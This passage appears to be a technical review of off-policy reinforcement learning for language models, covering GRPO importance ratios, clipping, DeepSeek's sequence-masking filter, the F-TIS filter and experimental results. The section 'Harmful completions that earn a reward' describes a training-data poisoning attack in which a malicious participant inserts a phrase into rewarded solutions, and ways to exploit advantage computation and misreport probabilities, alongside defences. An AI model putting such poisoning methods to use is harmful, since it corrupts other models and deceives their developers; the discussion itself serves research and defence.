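With the baseline at the mean, the policy converges to the second-best answer because the behaviour policy generated it more often, and new data from the converged policy will never contain the best answer. With a baseline of 0.2, the best answer keeps some probability, and after seven more rounds of generating data and training, it is the most likely answer. A baseline of 0.9 can make the policy converge to the answer with a reward of 0 if the starting policy already strongly favours it.

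The theorem assumes that the set of completions is finite, that each has its own freely adjustable logit, and that the behaviour policy gives each some probability. It also assumes exact average updates instead of sampled ones, with no importance ratios or clipping, a small enough learning rate, and enough updates to reach the limit. A language model violates most of these assumptions, and V_μ differs from prompt to prompt. Arnal and colleagues handle the variation in V_μ by subtracting each prompt's mean reward and then applying a common shift.

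The row with a baseline of 0.2 helps to reconcile this theorem with Le Roux and colleagues' result. The worst answer has an advantage of −0.2, so the objective has no upper bound and that answer's logit keeps falling forever, at a rate that approaches 0.06η per update. The policy still converges to one better than the behaviour policy. In a table with one logit per answer, a logit can go to minus infinity without changing the others, but a neural network computes all its logits from the same parameters and must keep changing them to keep lowering one logit. Le Roux and colleagues prove only that the objective has no upper bound, although they say that any positive minimum weight on failures must eventually make the model degenerate.

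GRPO's usual baseline is the group's mean reward, which estimates V_μ. Using this baseline without ratios or clipping therefore puts training at the critical value, where the guarantee no longer applies. All seven Llama runs that Arnal and colleagues trained with this baseline collapsed, which is at least consistent with the theorem. Yao and colleagues show that lowering the baseline amounts to adding a penalty on KL(μ ‖ π), which agrees with the decomposition above.

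Dropping failures can have a similar effect. Blagoev and colleagues compute the group's advantages before filtering. In a group with three successes at +1.73 and nine failures at −0.58, the advantages add up to zero. If the filter drops four failures, the remaining advantages add up to about +2.3, so on balance the update pulls the policy towards the data. The theorem does not cover this case, since the set of dropped completions changes with the current policy.

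### What the ratio and clipping do to a penalty

For a token with a negative advantage, the PPO and GRPO objective min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) behaves in three ways. Take A = −1 and ε = 0.2.

If the ratio ρ is below 0.8, the objective is constant at −0.8, so the gradient is zero. Between 0.8 and 1.2, the objective is −ρ, and the gradient is ρ times the REINFORCE gradient. Above 1.2, the objective is the smaller of −ρ and −1.2, which is −ρ, so clipping has no effect and the gradient keeps growing with ρ.

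The table gives the size of the push as a multiple of the REINFORCE gradient. The last column adds a cap of 3.

| Importance ratio | No ratio | Ratio alone | Ratio and clipping | With a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The ratio and clipping both limit further pushes on a failed token that has already become unlikely. Clipping stops the push at 80% of the token's probability under the behaviour policy, although updates on other tokens can still lower it further. This limit is reset whenever the behaviour policy is refreshed, so ten batches that each take a token to its limit would leave it with about 11% of its original probability. If the data are fresh, however, the token is sampled less often as its probability falls.

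The ratio is 100 when the behaviour policy drew a token with probability 0.001 and the current policy gives it 0.1. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) identifies such ratios as a major cause of gradient spikes that led to collapse, particularly in larger models. It caps the ratio when the advantage is negative. *AsyncWebRL* (2026) uses a similar cap, called dual clipping. PPO also lacks this cap, but *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* argues that large ratios are a greater risk for GRPO. PPO estimates an advantage for each token, so a useful token rarely gets a large negative one, whereas GRPO penalizes every token of a failed completion.

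A divergence filter that averages log(μ/π) handles this last problem poorly. A token with π/μ = 100 contributes −4.6 to the sum, which makes the completion look closer to the current policy.

Importance sampling has a bounded objective, so in theory the ratio alone should be enough to stop negative updates. But GRPO's token ratios ignore the preceding text, as Tian and colleagues stress. Suppose a failed completion begins with a phrase that is now 10,000 times less likely than when the behaviour policy wrote it. A later token whose own ratio is near 1 still gets a full-sized update, 10,000 times what the exact weight would allow. TOPR avoids this by weighting the whole completion.

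The experiments also suggest that multiplying by the token ratio has little effect by itself. When Zhang and colleagues removed this multiplier but kept clipping, training on Countdown with two updates per batch remained stable. When they kept the multiplier and removed clipping, training became unstable. Yao and colleagues likewise found that clipped training on GSM8K worked about equally well with and without the multiplier, while plain REINFORCE collapsed. But clipping is not always necessary. Zhang and colleagues also ran a GRPO variant that doesn't divide advantages by the standard deviation, and it stayed stable without clipping for the full 300 steps.

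### When the ratio starts at 1

This protection requires the denominator of the ratio to be the completion's probability under the policy that generated it. If the software treats off-policy data as on-policy, it computes the denominator from the current policy, and every ratio starts at 1.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that clipping can be switched on without having any effect. Suppose another model gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the current policy gives it 0.05. The true ratio is 0.25, so clipping would block any further penalty. If the software uses 0.05 as the denominator instead, the ratio is 1 and the token gets the full penalty. With one update per batch, clipping never acts, and the update is uncorrected REINFORCE on the unbounded objective. With several updates per batch, the probability can fall to 0.04 before clipping blocks the penalty, and the next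 use of the data resets the ratio to 1.

The first two-model experiment of Blagoev and colleagues did this deliberately, but it can also happen by accident. In *Probe the Harness*, Pan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K with stale data in 21 runs. The training library recomputed the "old" probabilities with the current weights before each update, and the logs recorded no clipped tokens in any of these runs. In three of them, the generating program received new weights only every 96 updates. The KL estimate between the two policies in those three runs reached 7 to 9 per token, meaning that a typical token had become one thousand to eight thousand times less likely. Accuracy peaked at 73–74% and then fell below 30% in all three.

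When Pan multiplied each token's update by the ratio of the token's current probability to its recorded probability, capped at 2, accuracy ended at 76–79%. This correction applied to both successes and failures, so the comparison shows that omitting the ratio caused the collapse, but it doesn't show that the failures caused it.

When the ratio is computed with the recorded probabilities, it does not start at exactly 1 because of training-inference mismatch. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that clipping may then exclude some tokens before any learning has taken place.

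### What the proofs leave open

For a table of logits, we can calculate how fast the policy degenerates. In the three-answer example with a baseline of 0.58 and a learning rate of 1, the ratio of the best answer's probability to the second-best's falls by a factor of e about every 11 updates. No comparable rate is known for a language model, and small changes in the setup can have a large effect. When Pan refreshed the generating program every 64 updates instead of 96, the uncorrected runs still had 74–78% accuracy after 100 updates. One of these runs continued to 300 updates, and its accuracy fell from a peak of 82% to 72%.

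The damage can also appear well after its cause. In another of Pan's setups, an error made the first 33 updates use the same 48 completions. Even with token ratios capped at 2, the reward fell to zero, but only after update 50, long after the repetition had stopped. Training worked when the data was just as old but each update used a new batch, so the data's age alone doesn't explain the collapse.

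The proofs also do not show which tokens gain the lost probability in a real model. The objective contains only completions in the data, which leaves out almost every possible string of text. In the tabular model with the group mean as the baseline, the logit of an absent completion never moves, while those of the successes rise. Gibberish that is absent from the data therefore becomes less likely, and the policy narrows to a single success, which resembles low-entropy collapse. This narrowing happens only over the long run. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* finds that, over a single step, pushing a policy away from stale data has no fixed effect on entropy. If penalties on old failures do produce random text, the cause must be something the tabular model leaves out, most plausibly the weights that different contexts share.

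## How the divergence filter decides what to drop

A divergence filter drops the failures that the current policy has become unlikely to write. We can do this without knowing exactly how penalties on old failures damage a model. DeepSeek published one rule for identifying these failures, and Blagoev and colleagues published another. A threshold that works under one rule may drop almost everything, or nothing, under the other.

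### DeepSeek's rule

DeepSeek introduced its version, Off-Policy Sequence Masking, in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, in December 2025. For each completion of T tokens, the software computes the average log-ratio

D = (1/T) · Σ_t log( μ(y_t | s_t) / π_θ(y_t | s_t) )

This is the simple estimate of KL(μ ‖ π_θ) from earlier. DeepSeek writes π_old for the behaviour policy μ. The mask M is 0 if the advantage is negative and D exceeds a threshold δ. Otherwise it is 1. The mask multiplies the completion's part of the GRPO objective:

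(1/G) Σ_i (1/T_i) Σ_t [ M_i · min( ρ_t A_i , clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i ) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ]

G is the number of completions in the group, and π_ref is the frozen copy of the model from before training. A mask of 0 removes a completion's reward-based term from the update but keeps the penalty for moving away from the frozen copy, so a dropped completion can still have a small effect if β is above zero. The factors 1/G and 1/T_i do not change, so the remaining completions do not gain weight when others are dropped.

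A correct completion can have a negative advantage. DeepSeek's rewards for reasoning tasks include a length penalty, for example, so a correct but long-winded solution can score below the average on an easy problem. The filter treats it like any other completion with a negative advantage.

Clipping stops the penalty on a token in a failed completion once the token's importance ratio has fallen below 0.8. The filter can also stop it on the other tokens in that completion. Suppose a failed completion has 500 tokens, of which 60 have become 100 times less likely and 440 have not changed. The average log-ratio is 60 × 4.61 / 500, or about 0.55. Clipping stops the penalty on only the 60 tokens, while a filter with δ = 0.5 stops it on all 500. Many of the 440 unchanged tokens probably follow text that the current policy would rarely write, and Tian and colleagues traced collapse to such tokens.

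The filter can miss the same problem when the unlikely text is short. If a completion's opening phrase has become 10,000 times less likely and the probabilities of the later tokens haven't changed, the log-ratios add up to 9.2, which averages only 0.018 over 500 tokens. With δ = 0.5, the filter would drop the completion only if it had 18 tokens or fewer. A wrong answer in French might therefore pass the filter if only its first few words were unlikely.

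### One threshold for staleness and mismatch

DeepSeek takes the numerator of the log-ratio from the probabilities that the inference software returned while generating the completion, rather than recomputing it in the training software with the same weights. It does this so that the average includes training-inference mismatch as well as staleness.

In the earlier example, mismatch lowers a token's probability from 0.20 to 0.19, which adds 0.05 to the log-ratio. Staleness then lowers the probability to 0.05, which adds 1.34. A filter that used the training software's own old probability would measure only the 1.34 from staleness.

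*A geometric view of off-policy sequence masking* treats δ as a combined limit on mismatch and staleness. If mismatch contributes an average of 0.1, a threshold of 0.5 leaves 0.4 for staleness. Mismatch is fixed once the completion exists, so the software can compute it once per batch, but it must recompute staleness at every update.

DeepSeek also removes two sources of mismatch before the filter measures divergence. One comes from its mixture-of-experts model, which passes each token through only a few of many subnetworks. The inference and training software may select different subnetworks for the same token, so DeepSeek records the selections made during inference and reuses them in training.

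The other source is top-p sampling, which excludes the least likely tokens at each step and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the inference software samples from the top 95% and the training software uses the whole vocabulary, a token can look up to 5% less likely in training even though the model hasn't changed. DeepSeek stores the list of excluded tokens and excludes them in training too. Without this step, the difference caused by the sampling method would count towards the threshold.

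### A floor on the geometric mean

The average log-ratio has a simple interpretation in terms of importance ratios. Reversing its sign and taking the exponential turns the condition D > δ into

(ρ_1 · ρ_2 · … · ρ_T)^(1/T) < e^(−δ)

The left side is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so DeepSeek's rule drops a failure when that mean falls below e^(−δ). This reformulation comes from *a geometric view of off-policy sequence masking*.

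| Threshold δ | Lowest geometric mean that the filter keeps |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 |

DeepSeek does not give the threshold it used. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, part of the documentation for the training library TRL, suggests starting at 0.5 and raising the threshold if the filter drops too many completions.

The filter drops a failed completion only if the geometric mean of its token probability ratios falls below the floor. If the completion has become more likely since the behaviour policy generated it, the mean is above 1 and the filter keeps it, however large the change. This makes sense if the aim is to learn from the current policy's own mistakes, but other safeguards must handle large ratios. Log-ratios of opposite sign can also cancel within a completion, so the filter can keep one even when individual token probabilities have changed a lot.

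A threshold of 0.5 is lenient compared with TOPR, which practically drops a failed completion of 1,000 tokens once its average log-ratio reaches 0.01. DeepSeek's filter with δ = 0.5 would keep that completion until the average reached 0.5, when the whole completion would be about 10²¹⁷ times less likely than when it was generated. Until then, only the token ratios and clipping limit the penalty.

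### The F-TIS filter

The method that Blagoev and colleagues propose, F-TIS, stands for filtered truncated importance sampling. It multiplies each token's update by its importance ratio, capped at 2, and adds a filter that sets a completion's advantage to zero if the advantage is negative and

KL(π_θ ‖ μ) > g

They use g = 50, after also trying 5, 10 and 100. The two policies appear in the opposite order from DeepSeek's rule, which matters most for the completions the filter is meant to catch.

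Suppose the behaviour policy gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the current policy gives them 0.999 and 0.001. KL(μ ‖ π_θ) is about 2.76 and would keep growing if the current policy made the second token less likely. KL(π_θ ‖ μ) is about 0.69 and could hardly rise, because a token with almost no probability under the current policy has almost no weight in the average. DeepSeek's direction, KL(μ ‖ π_θ), is therefore better suited to finding failures that the current policy is now unlikely to generate.

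DeepSeek's direction of the divergence is also easier to estimate from tokens that μ generated. The receiving model in F-TIS has to use those tokens, because the machines exchange only tokens and their log-probabilities, at 8 bytes per token. Blagoev and colleagues do not specify an estimator or say whether they sum or average the values over the completion.

The choice makes an enormous difference. The table shows what a single token contributes under three possible formulas:

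| Importance ratio ρ | log(1/ρ) | ρ · log ρ | 1/ρ − 1 + log ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | −0.001 | 9,990 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | −0.15 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.006 |
| 1.5 | −0.41 | 0.61 | 0.07 |

The first formula is DeepSeek's. The second reweights samples from μ to estimate KL(π_θ ‖ μ), and unlikely tokens contribute little to the estimate. The third is the estimator that GRPO software commonly uses to penalise distance from the frozen copy, with the behaviour policy in place of the frozen copy. It is called KL(π_θ ‖ μ), but it is unbiased only on tokens that π_θ generated.

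With DeepSeek's formula, the simplest reading of the threshold g = 50 is that it is a sum over tokens, which a mean of 0.1 over 500 tokens would reach. It cannot be an average, because failures would then have to be less likely under the current policy by a factor of e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, per token to be dropped. Even a model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would give an average of at most 12, so the filter would never drop anything. In the experiments, however, adding the filter visibly changed training.

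The filter could still average the third formula over a completion's tokens. In a 100-token completion, one token with a ratio of 0.0001 would raise that average to about 100, which would be enough for the filter to drop the whole completion. Such a filter would be very different from DeepSeek's, even though both papers describe theirs as a threshold on a KL divergence.

### Sum or mean

If the threshold applies to a sum, the drift it allows per token shrinks as completions get longer:

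| Tokens in the completion | Mean log-ratio when the sum reaches 50 | Sum when the mean reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 500 | 0.1 | 250 |
| 2,000 | 0.025 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 5,000 |

For a 100-token sample, limiting the sum to g = 50 is equivalent to limiting the mean to δ = 0.5. At 10,000 tokens, the limit on the sum is a hundred times stricter, and small numerical differences between two programs might exceed it. Blagoev and colleagues used school mathematics problems with short solutions, so the choice between sum and mean probably mattered less there than it would for a model that reasons at length.

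A summed threshold drops long completions more often than short ones, and training doesn't penalize the wrong answers it drops. Suppose two wrong answers both have a mean log-ratio of 0.2, but one has 200 tokens and the other has 1,000. Their sums are 40 and 200. With a threshold of g = 50, the filter keeps the short answer, so training makes it less likely, but drops the long one. Over many updates, this could encourage the policy to produce longer wrong answers.

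A filter that also drops successes has the opposite problem of leaving mainly short answers to learn from. *A geometric view of off-policy sequence masking* considers a rule that keeps a completion only if the product of its token ratios is at most 2. With a drift of 0.1% per token, the rule would keep most completions of 100 tokens and reject nearly all those of 2,000, whatever their quality. An average avoids both problems because it does not grow with length.

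### One update from start to finish

Take the group of 12 completions from earlier, with three successes and nine failures. An update with the filter goes as follows:

1. The inference software writes the 12 completions and stores the log-probability of each token it draws.
2. A program checks the answers and gives three completions a reward of 1 and nine a reward of 0.
3. The training software computes the advantages from all 12 rewards. Each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58.
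4. The training software runs the current policy over the completions and estimates each one's divergence.
5. Six failures exceed the threshold and get a mask of 0. The other three failures and all the successes get a mask of 1.
6. The optimizer updates the weights using the six remaining completions.

When the software uses a batch for several updates, it repeats the last three steps each time with the latest weights. A failed response that the filter kept at first may later exceed the threshold, because the current policy has moved further from the one that generated it.

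After the filter drops six failures, the advantages no longer cancel. They add up to about +3.46, an average of +0.58 for each of the six remaining completions. Ignoring clipping and importance ratios, the update has two parts. The first is a balanced comparison, with advantages of +1.15 for the successes and −1.15 for the failures. The second adds +0.58 to the advantage of all six completions, which shifts the update as a whole towards imitating them, as ordinary fine-tuning would. The failures still lose probability on balance.

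The software could restore the balance by computing the advantages again after dropping the failures. The table shows what would happen:

| Failures dropped | Sum of original advantages | Recomputed advantage of a success | Recomputed advantage of a remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +2.31 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 6 | +3.46 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 9 | +5.20 | 0 | none left |

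Recomputing the advantages after filtering would make the problem look easier than it is. The policy solved it a quarter of the time, but without the six dropped failures, the success rate would appear to be half. Each success would get a smaller advantage, and the penalty on each remaining failure would nearly double. If the filter dropped all nine failures, the three successes would have identical rewards, and the model would learn nothing from them. DeepSeek and Blagoev et al. avoid this by computing the advantages from every completion, including those the filter drops.

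The case in the last row may be quite common in F-TIS. In its standard arrangement, one model writes all 12 completions for a prompt and shares them with the other. A model's own failures are close to its current policy, so they usually pass the filter. When the other model wrote the completions, most of the failures may exceed the threshold and be dropped, which makes training on that prompt close to supervised fine-tuning on the other model's correct answers.

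### Why the filter spares successes

In their blog post about F-TIS, Blagoev and colleagues distinguish failures close to the current policy, which can still teach the model what to avoid, from distant ones, which push it away from something it was already unlikely to do. *A geometric view of off-policy sequence masking* makes a similar point, that lowering the probability of a distant failure is wasteful at best. A distant success may be worth keeping because it may contain a solution that the current policy would rarely find by itself.

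Keeping a successful sample that is far from the current policy is also less risky than keeping a failed one, because the gradient that makes the success more likely shrinks as its probability rises.

It is still biased, though. Training on another policy's completions maximizes only an approximation of the expected reward. Li, Liu and colleagues show in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* that the classical bounds on the resulting error grow with the square of the completion's length, so they guarantee nothing for long completions. The error comes from the difference between the policies, and a completion's success does not reduce that difference.

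Suppose two methods solve a problem equally well, and an older copy of the model mostly used the first while the current policy mostly uses the second. Most of the old successes will use the first method. Without importance ratios, training on them pulls the policy back toward that method without improving accuracy. This bias seems more likely to slow learning than to produce gibberish, but rewarding unlikely tokens also raises the probability of other unlikely tokens, as in the five-token example.

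Importance ratios reduce the bias. In DeepSeek's objective, a token in a successful completion with a ratio of 0.05 gets a twentieth of the usual weight. F-TIS scales down such tokens too, because it caps only ratios above 2. The model therefore doesn't learn at full strength from the successes the filter keeps, unless the training run omits the ratios. But predictable tokens after an unlikely opening still get full weight, as they do in failures.

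### Implementations and defaults

Hugging Face's TRL implements DeepSeek's rule in *grpo_trainer.py*. For each token, the code subtracts the current log-probability from the one the inference software recorded, then averages the differences. It keeps a completion if its advantage is at least zero or the average is at most the threshold. The average covers only text the model wrote, so it excludes the prompt, padding and anything an external tool returned. The code treats the log-probabilities as constants when it computes the mask, so training cannot lower the loss by moving a completion across the threshold.

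Dropped tokens still count in the denominator when TRL averages the loss. If the filter drops half the tokens in a batch, the rest keep their original weight and the update generally gets smaller.

According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the filter is off until a developer sets a positive threshold. It is also off by default in Swift, another open-source training library, whose *Training-Inference-Mismatch* page gives the same rule, with an average over the completion's tokens. Swift can also log two estimates of KL(μ ‖ π_θ) without changing the loss, so a developer can see how far apart the policies usually are before choosing a threshold. PyTorch's reinforcement learning library has a related option that evaluates each token separately, using the square of its log-ratio.

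Both TRL and Swift use the inference software's log-probabilities if available, and otherwise fall back on those the training software computed before the update. The fallback can measure staleness but not mismatch. It would also fail on completions from another model. Their average log-ratio would start at zero, for the same reason that their importance ratios would start at 1, so the filter would keep even the strangest ones.

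TRL has a second filter that is on by default when vLLM, a program for fast text generation, generates the completions. For each completion, TRL divides the probability that the training software gives the whole text by the probability that vLLM gives it with the same weights. If this ratio is more than three, TRL drops the completion, whether it succeeded or failed. Otherwise, TRL multiplies the completion's update by the ratio.

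The default correction already removes much of the mismatch that DeepSeek's rule is meant to catch. It gives almost no weight to a 1,000-token completion if mismatch alone produces an average log-ratio of 0.01. With the default settings, turning on the divergence filter therefore mainly adds protection against staleness. The default correction also shrinks the updates from successful completions to which the training software assigns a lower probability, while DeepSeek's rule would leave those updates unchanged.

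## Experiments that train with and without the filter

While developing F-TIS, Blagoev and colleagues compared training runs that differed only in whether the divergence filter was on, and plotted accuracy throughout training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes the filter's benefit only in general terms. Other 2026 papers test similar filters, and in one, a filter that dropped only failures led to worse results on mathematics than no filter.

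### Two models that share their answers

In the F-TIS experiments, two Qwen2.5 models trained side by side on GSM8K for 50 iterations. Each model took half of the problems in a batch, generated 12 completions for each problem, and sent them to the other model. Both models then trained on all the completions, so about half of each model's training data was off-policy. The paper's text gives a batch size of 24 problems, but its table of settings gives 16.

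Blagoev and colleagues tried six pairs of models. Two pairs combined a 1.5-billion-parameter (1.5B) model with a 3B one, with one pair using base models and the other using the programming-focused Coder versions. Two more combined a base model with a Coder model of the same size. The last two combined a base model with a copy of itself trained with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They measured accuracy on held-out GSM8K problems, with the model always choosing its most likely next token. For comparison, they also trained each model alone on its own completions.

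### Turning the filter on

When the 1.5B and 3B base models shared completions without any correction, they ended up well below their solo accuracy. In the same setup with the filter on at a threshold of g = 50, training remained stable and accuracy came close to the solo level.

Only the filter changed, so this is good evidence that it prevents collapse in this setting. It is weaker evidence for the reasoning behind the filter, because dropping completions also reduces the amount of off-policy data in each update, and this alone might have helped. The paper doesn't include a run that drops the same number of the partner's completions at random, which would separate the two explanations.

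The unfiltered run is also easy to improve on because it used no importance ratios. Most training software already uses them, so a developer would want to know what the filter adds to them.

### Combining the filter with importance ratios

Blagoev and colleagues also trained the 1.5B and 3B pair using either the usual clipped importance ratio of PPO and GRPO or the ratio capped at 2 that F-TIS uses. The table shows the results with and without the filter.

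| Correction | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| None | Well below solo training | Close to solo training |
| Clipped ratio | Similar to the capped ratio for the 1.5B model, clearly worse for the 3B model | Faster start than the capped ratio, but worse later |
| Ratio capped at 2 | Clearly better than the clipped ratio for the 3B model | Slower start than solo training, but nearly the same final accuracy |

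The two cells in the bottom row come from separate graphs, and no graph compares them directly. We therefore don't know how much of F-TIS's final accuracy comes from the filter and how much from the capped ratio. We have some reason to expect the filter to help, because it can remove the penalties that the capped ratio leaves on predictable tokens after an unlikely opening, but no experiment measures this.

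The slow start appeared in all the F-TIS experiments. Training with a partner generally matched solo training, but the 3B model with LoRA learned much better with a fully trained partner than alone.

### Choosing the threshold

Blagoev and colleagues repeated the size experiments with thresholds of 5, 10, 50 and 100. The 1.5B model improved most with a low threshold, especially early in training. The 3B model did better at 50, which they used in all their other experiments.

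Their explanation is that early outputs are often close to random, so a small model learns little from another model's failures, and that the larger model benefits later because distant failures help it explore. Another possibility is that a strict filter leaves the 1.5B model mostly imitating the 3B model's correct solutions, which should help it early in training.

If g applies to a sum over tokens, then for a 200-token solution the four thresholds correspond to average log-ratios of 0.025, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.5. The strictest setting would then allow a twentieth as much drift as the loosest. The curves differ across this range, so the threshold affects training even when the ratio is capped, which is indirect evidence that the filter isn't redundant.

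The evidence for 50 as a general recommendation is weaker. Blagoev and colleagues chose it using the same task and the same kinds of model pairs that they used to evaluate the method, so the final results probably overstate the method's performance a little.

### Results on harder mathematics

After training, Blagoev and colleagues tested the models on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems that they had not used in training. The scores below are percentages.

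| Model | Partner | Alone | With F-TIS | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B base | 3B base | 40.6 | 47.0 | +6.4 |
| 3B base | 1.5B base | 57.5 | 54.0 | −3.5 |
| 1.5B Coder | 3B Coder | 41.0 | 47.0 | +6.0 |
| 3B Coder | 1.5B Coder | 47.8 | 59.0 | +11.2 |
| 1.5B base | 1.5B Coder | 40.6 | 40.3 | −0.3 |
| 1.5B Coder | 1.5B base | 41.0 | 41.0 | 0 |
| 3B base | 3B Coder | 57.5 | 52.0 | −5.5 |
| 3B Coder | 3B base | 47.8 | 53.0 | +5.2 |
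| 1.5B base | 1.5B LoRA | 40.6 | 43.0 | +2.4 |
| 1.5B LoRA | 1.5B base | 41.2 | 43.0 | +1.8 |
| 3B base | 3B LoRA | 57.5 | 51.3 | −6.2 |
| 3B LoRA | 3B base | 50.0 | 56.0 | +6.0 |

Seven of the twelve scores rose, four fell and one stayed the same. Blagoev and colleagues note that the weaker model of a pair tended to gain and the stronger one to lose. The big exception is the 3B Coder model, which gained 11.2 points when trained with a partner that scored only 41.0 alone. They suggest that this model had overfitted to programming, and that training with a partner restored some of its mathematical reasoning.

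Chance could explain part of the pattern. A score near 50% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points if their errors are independent. Most of the changes are less than twice that. Each solo score also appears in several rows, so one unusual run can affect several comparisons. If the 3B base model had a lucky solo run, that alone would make it look worse with all three partners. An unlucky solo run would exaggerate both gains of the 3B Coder model.

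The table also provides little evidence about the filter, because it includes no run that caps the ratio without filtering. It compares sharing under F-TIS with not sharing.

### Seeds, scale and run length

Blagoev and colleagues do not state how many random seeds they used. This matters more for the claim that F-TIS matches solo training than for the contrast between collapse and stability. The contrast was large, but a difference of a few points would change the conclusion about matching solo training.

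The runs were also short. With 24 problems per batch, 50 iterations cover 1,200 problems, or about a sixth of GSM8K's training set. One of Pan's runs on the same dataset looked healthy after 100 updates and declined only later. The F-TIS experiments show that the filter prevents an early collapse, but a slower decline could still begin after 50 iterations.

All the models had 3 billion parameters or fewer, came from one family and were trained on one dataset. The off-policy data came from a partner model, whereas DeepSeek designed its filter for stale data and training-inference mismatch. Stale completions start close to the policy being trained and become distant as it updates, while a partner's are distant from the first update, so the filter would act on stale completions later and perhaps less often.

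The result also depended on how the models shared problems. In a further experiment, both models wrote part of the group for every problem, and the software computed advantages over the combined group. Accuracy fell noticeably, mainly for the 3B model. Blagoev and colleagues had predicted this drop, because each model's advantages then depend on its partner's success rate.

For example, suppose the 3B model solves a problem in five of its six attempts and the 1.5B model in one of six. The combined success rate is one half, so every success gets an advantage of +1 and every failure −1. The advantages sum to +4 for the 3B model's completions and −4 for the 1.5B model's. Training on the other model's completions therefore moves the 1.5B model towards the 3B model's text, but moves the 3B model away from the 1.5B model's text unless the filter drops enough failures. This may be why the 3B model's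 performance suffered more.

### Harmful completions that earn a reward

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied what happens when one participant in shared training is malicious. Its experiments point to a risk in a filter that keeps every successful completion. Blagoev and colleagues later cited this work of their own, alongside DeepSeek's, as a precedent for filtering off-policy completions, but it did not use the divergence filter.

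In one attack, the malicious participant inserted the phrase "All hail to the thief" into correct solutions to GSM8K problems. The reward depended only on the format and the final answer, so these solutions received the full reward, and GRPO reinforced every token in them. When the malicious participant supplied a quarter of the completions, nearly all of the honest models' answers contained the phrase within about 40 iterations. Each experiment used five seeds.

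The divergence filter would have kept these completions however improbable the phrase was, because their advantages were positive. The two defences in *Hail to the Thief* ignore the sign of the advantage. One checks that every token is among the receiving model's 50 most probable tokens. This works only if all the participants have the same model, so it would not suit the mixed pairs in F-TIS. The other uses a separate language model to judge each completion and sets the reward to zero if it finds something malicious. Both defences stopped the inserted phrase.

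The attack could even exploit the filter's rule for computing advantages. *Hail to the Thief* suggests that an attacker who controls a whole group should fill half of it with poisoned solutions and the other half with gibberish, to give the poisoned half a high advantage. In a group of 12, each of the six poisoned solutions would get an advantage of +1. F-TIS would probably drop the gibberish, but only after using it to compute the advantages, so the poisoned solutions would keep their +1. The importance ratio would weaken the update towards an improbable phrase, but the attacker supplies the probabilities in the ratio's denominator and could misreport them.

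### Dropping only failures, or successes too

The rule that drops only failures did less well in an experiment on larger models. In *CARM*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on competition mathematics for up to 120 iterations. Their data was off-policy because of staleness and training-inference mismatch, as in DeepSeek's case. All the runs kept GRPO's clipping, so the baseline was stronger than the unfiltered run of Blagoev and colleagues.

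The first filter tested computes the average log-ratio, as DeepSeek's does, but drops a completion if the average is too far from zero in either direction, whether the completion succeeded or failed. The average score over four mathematics tests rose from 43.7% to 61.6% for the 4B model, and from 64.1% to 67.3% for the 9B model. The filter dropped more than half of all completions.

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues asked whether it was better to drop only failures. They used their own measure of distance, the average absolute log-ratio, so that increases and decreases in token probability could not cancel. The scores for the 9B model, with the unfiltered runs from the main comparison, were as follows:

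| Completions the filter can drop | AIME mathematics, 2024–2026 | LiveCodeBench programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 38.5% |
| Failures only | 60.3% | 42.2% |
| Failures and successes | 75.6% | 50.6% |

On mathematics, filtering only failures did about ten points worse than not filtering. On programming, it did better than not filtering but much worse than filtering both successes and failures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a correct completion can also be too stale to learn from safely. The imbalance that a strict filter creates between successes and failures may also contribute to the weaker results.

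This isn't quite a test of DeepSeek's rule, because a filter based on absolute log-ratios can also drop failures that have become more likely since the model wrote them. Zhang and colleagues also used the same threshold for both versions of the filter, although a looser one might suit the version that drops only failures.

Their thresholds were very strict, at about 0.02 to 0.04 for the absolute log-ratio, while Hugging Face suggests starting at 0.5 for DeepSeek's rule. With the ordinary average, the 4B model's AIME score was 50.8% without the filter, 69.2% at a threshold of about 0.005, and 52.6% at about 0.02. In a setup like this, a threshold of 0.5 would probably drop almost no samples.

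The scores are better evidence about peak accuracy than about stability. For each mathematics run, Zhang and colleagues reported the point in training with the highest AIME score, so a run that peaked and then collapsed could still score well. They also chose the thresholds by AIME score. This favours the filtered runs because the unfiltered run had no threshold to adjust. Neither choice explains why dropping only failures did so much worse than dropping both.

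### Filters for stale completions

A filter that restores accuracy can also reduce speed. *RollVerify* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 500 steps with partial rollouts, in which the system pauses long completions and finishes them later with newer weights. The filter used the average distance of the token ratios from 1, which doesn't depend on the advantage.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPU days |
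|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy | 29.4 | 27.4 | 30.1 |
| Partial rollouts, no filter | 19.5 | 19.1 | 19.4 |
| Filter at 0.02 | 21.1 | 20.3 | 27.1 |
| Filter at 0.01 | 27.7 | 24.2 | 29.0 |

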